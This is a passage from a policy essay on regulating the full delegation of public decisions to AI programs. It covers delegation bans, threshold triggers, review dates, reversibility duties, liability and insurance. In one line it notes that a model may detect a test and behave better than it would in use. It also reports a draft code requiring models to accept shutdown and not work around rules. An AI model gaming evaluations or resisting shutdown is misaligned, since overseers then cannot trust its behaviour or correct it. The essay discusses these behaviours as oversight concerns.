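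Guerreiro and colleagues' model, described earlier, gives theoretical support to limited experiments. But a year is too short to reveal much deskilling, though it might be long enough to show how landlords exploit a housing program. Sandboxes can also produce biased evidence, since companies with good products are more likely to volunteer, and a regulator that has helped design a system for a year may be reluctant to reject it.

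Legislators can instead forbid full delegation where a mistake would do most harm. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary unless a licensed clinician makes the decision. Insurers can still use AI to process claims, so approvals can be fast. Legislators can pass a ban like this without evidence about a particular system, though they do have to judge which mistakes are worst.

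Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for such boundaries in American administrative law, which limits what Congress can hand over to expert agencies. Congress must give an agency a guiding principle and be especially explicit about questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that people should likewise keep the main say over some decisions about AI, such as where to set thresholds for critical risks. Decisions they do hand over could be reviewed the way courts review agencies. Judges who can't assess an agency's technical judgement can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Checking the reasons is harder with AI, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

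A ban on delegation fails if human review becomes a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If doctors reviewed claims this way under California's rule, a licensed clinician would sign every refusal, but patients would be no better off.

### If-then triggers

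Legislators can also pass a rule that takes effect only if a measurement later crosses a threshold. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes laws that raise unemployment benefits if AI destroys jobs, or require stronger safeguards as models become more capable. People who disagree about whether a harm will occur can still agree on what to do if it does, and companies know in advance what they will have to do.

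Many AI companies already make voluntary commitments of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Skladany objects that such promises don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and let companies decide privately what is safe enough. SB 53 penalizes the largest companies if they don't follow their own frameworks, but each company still chooses its own thresholds. If it is about to cross one, it can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

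The computing power used in training is a popular trigger for regulation because a developer knows it before release. It is a rough guide to danger, since a more efficient method can produce a more capable model with less computing power. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation praises SB 53 but thinks its definition of a frontier model could be better. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, where a mistake means only some unnecessary paperwork. They accept that a rule restricting how people can use a model would need a more careful test.

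For full delegation, officers' own performance would be a better trigger. Suppose they judge 85% of difficult cases correctly, and the office must return a third of all cases to them if their score on a monthly test without the program falls below 80%. The table shows how well this trigger works with two sizes of test.

| | 100 cases a month | 500 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | 56% | About 1% |
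| Chance that one test detects a real fall to 78% | 64% | 85% |
| Officers' time, at half an hour a case | 50 hours a month | 250 hours a month |

The larger test is much more reliable. It takes more hours than one full-time officer works, but those hours also keep officers in practice. A sensible rule could start with the small test and require the large one only after a bad result. It could also relax, for example to quarterly tests after three years of good results.

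Any trigger gives people a reason to avoid setting it off. An office might choose easy cases, so an outside body should select the cases at random. When the trigger is a test of the model itself, the model may detect the test and behave better than it would in use. A trigger also can't protect against a harm that nobody has thought to measure.

### Review dates and planned revision

Regulators can schedule a review of a rule without waiting for a measurement to trigger it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), an essay published by George Washington University, recommends that regulators make planned revision their default for new technologies, mainly because little is known at first and the technology keeps changing. The essay also describes regulation as itself a technology, with benefits and side effects that people discover through use.

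The regulator would first issue a provisional rule and say what data it will collect, then tighten, loosen or drop the rule at each review. SB 53 includes a small version of this. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, but legislators can ignore the advice.

Reviews fail when nobody has collected the data, or when lobbying matters more than the results. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review that regulators will need to rebuild their own processes around observing and adjusting. That is harder than writing a review date into a law. A review can also come too early. If deskilling takes eight years, reviews after three and six years may find little, and officials could mistake this for proof of safety.

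If the rule lapses automatically when the review doesn't take place, its opponents can end it by delaying the vote. If it continues automatically, its supporters can keep it by doing the same. The choice should depend on whether it is easier to correct ending the rule by mistake or keeping it by mistake. A duty to keep experienced officers should continue until someone repeals it, because a year without it could be enough for an office to close its assessment team. A ban on delegating a simple type of claim could lapse, since an office that still has experienced officers can take the claims back.

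*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* raises another problem, which is that people react to rules. A housing office might rename its program's decisions "recommendations" to escape a restriction. Because people will find ways round some rules, the essay advises regulators to prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it. For extreme outcomes, it suggests working through scenarios so that officials can imagine them before they occur.

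### Duties to keep delegation reversible

Regulators can prepare for harm by making sure that full delegation can be reversed. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open. As part of that effort, a regulator could require any office that fully delegates decisions to a program to keep staff who can take over, give them regular work without the program, and retain the power to stop it.

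This duty would begin at the handover, so nobody would have to prove harm first. EU law already imposes a similar duty on banks, which since January 2025 have had to keep tested plans for leaving a technology supplier that supports a critical function. For a related reason, the US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, after dropping them in the late 1990s. It did so partly out of concern that an attack could disable satellite navigation.

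To check that the fallback works, the regulator could order the yearly switch-off described earlier without warning the office of the date. If recovery takes longer each year, the office would have to keep more officers or take some decisions back from the machine. If results stay good, it could keep fewer officers. Ten offices might also list the same eight retired officers as their emergency staff, too few to staff them all in an emergency. An office can't detect this alone, but a national regulator can compare the lists.

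Stopping a program also has to leave people safe. If the housing office switches off a program that issues all payments, every tenant misses the rent. A better design would keep current payments going and suspend only new decisions to end payments. Qiao and colleagues similarly recommend that where harm could be widespread and hard to undo, developers keep the option to hand control to a human, reduce the system's functions or return to an earlier version, as well as to shut it down.

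Microsoft put part of this into a draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal, it requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. The code covers only the model's side of reversibility. To take decisions back from a program, the housing office also needs officers who can still decide cases.

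### Liability and insurance

Under liability rules, whoever causes harm pays for it. The rules take effect when an injured person makes a claim, so they impose little burden while evidence is thin. Insurers raise their prices or insist on precautions if claims increase, and lower their prices if claims stay rare. Gans finds that paying for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology beforehand, which is a good reason to use liability where people can see the harm and trace it.

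Many delegated decisions don't meet those conditions. Suppose only one in ten tenants who wrongly lose a payment discovers the mistake and wins compensation. The office then has an incentive to treat each mistake as if it did a tenth of the damage. Courts could award ten times the damage, but they would have to know how many victims never claim. When officers lose their judgement through deskilling, nobody may ever bring a claim, because the loss has no identifiable victim. If harm takes years to appear, the company responsible may no longer exist, as was true of many asbestos manufacturers by the time workers fell ill.

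The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, help with part of this. They cover software, and a court can presume that a defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the rules compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed benefit payment itself. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined in early 2025 had such a rule.

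Insurance also works badly when many customers use the same model. In the earlier example, 100 offices each have a 1% yearly chance of a breakdown. If each breakdown costs £1 million, claims average £1 million a year whether or not the programs are related. With unrelated programs, an insurer holding £5 million would run short about once in 1,900 years. If all the offices use one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer would face a £100 million bill about once a century. In late 2025, several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. This is a weak warning sign, because it may show only that insurers lack the data to set a price.

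### The case against acting early

Opponents of early rules also appeal to option value. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that holding off on regulation keeps choices open while information improves, and that detailed rules made with little information often do more harm than good. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues against "future proofing" the law and describes how earlier generations rushed to legislate against new things, including printing. A bad rule can then last for decades, as Europe's "solely automated" test did.

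Early rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to control. If compliance costs £2 million a year, a company with £500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of its revenue on it, while one with £5 million spends 40%. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of these changes faded by the end of the year, but the effect lasted in advertising. Large companies also help to write the rules. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest developers have the most influence over what those are.

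Delay also harms people. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, a city that kept Waymo's cars out in 2025 had serious crashes it could have avoided.

These are strong arguments against detailed restrictions on how people can use AI. They are weaker against a duty to count errors, which is easy to repeal if it proves useless. Even a fallback duty would be a burden, especially on small offices. An office with ten officers might have to keep eight of them, so small offices would need to share staff. Skladany adds that waiting can produce companies rich enough to influence the rules when they come. Opponents are right that premature rules can become entrenched, but so can delegation. An early rule is easier to justify if people could repeal it within a year but an office would need five years to rebuild its team.

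### Matching rules to what is known

The three states of knowledge from the first section call for different rules.

| What people know about the harm | Example in the housing office | Suitable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: the outcomes and their odds | Wrongly stopped payments | Error limits, staged permits, liability and insurance |
| Uncertainty: the outcomes only | Officers losing their judgement | Regular tests, if-then triggers, long trials, review dates |
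| Ignorance: not even all the outcomes | Effects nobody has named | Open-ended incident reports, access for researchers, a fallback and the power to stop |

Rules suited to risk rely on numbers. A regulator that applies them to an uncertain harm has to invent the numbers, which a supplier can then dispute. Rules suited to ignorance need no numbers, but an office can't use them to work out how many officers to keep. A harm can also move up the table as regulators learn more about it. If open-ended reports show that tenants in several districts have stopped applying because they expect a refusal, regulators can start to measure this harm, and a few years later they may know how common it is.

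Regulators also need to consider how fast a harm develops and whether people can undo it. Qiao and colleagues advise prompt containment for frequent harms that spread quickly, and sustained monitoring with early adjustment for those that accumulate. Stopped payments belong to the first group and deskilling to the second. The loss of the shared pool of experienced officers fits neither well, because monitoring would detect it too late. A regulator could instead start with a low national limit on how many offices give up their fallback, and raise it only when unannounced shutdowns show that the remaining officers can still rescue those offices.
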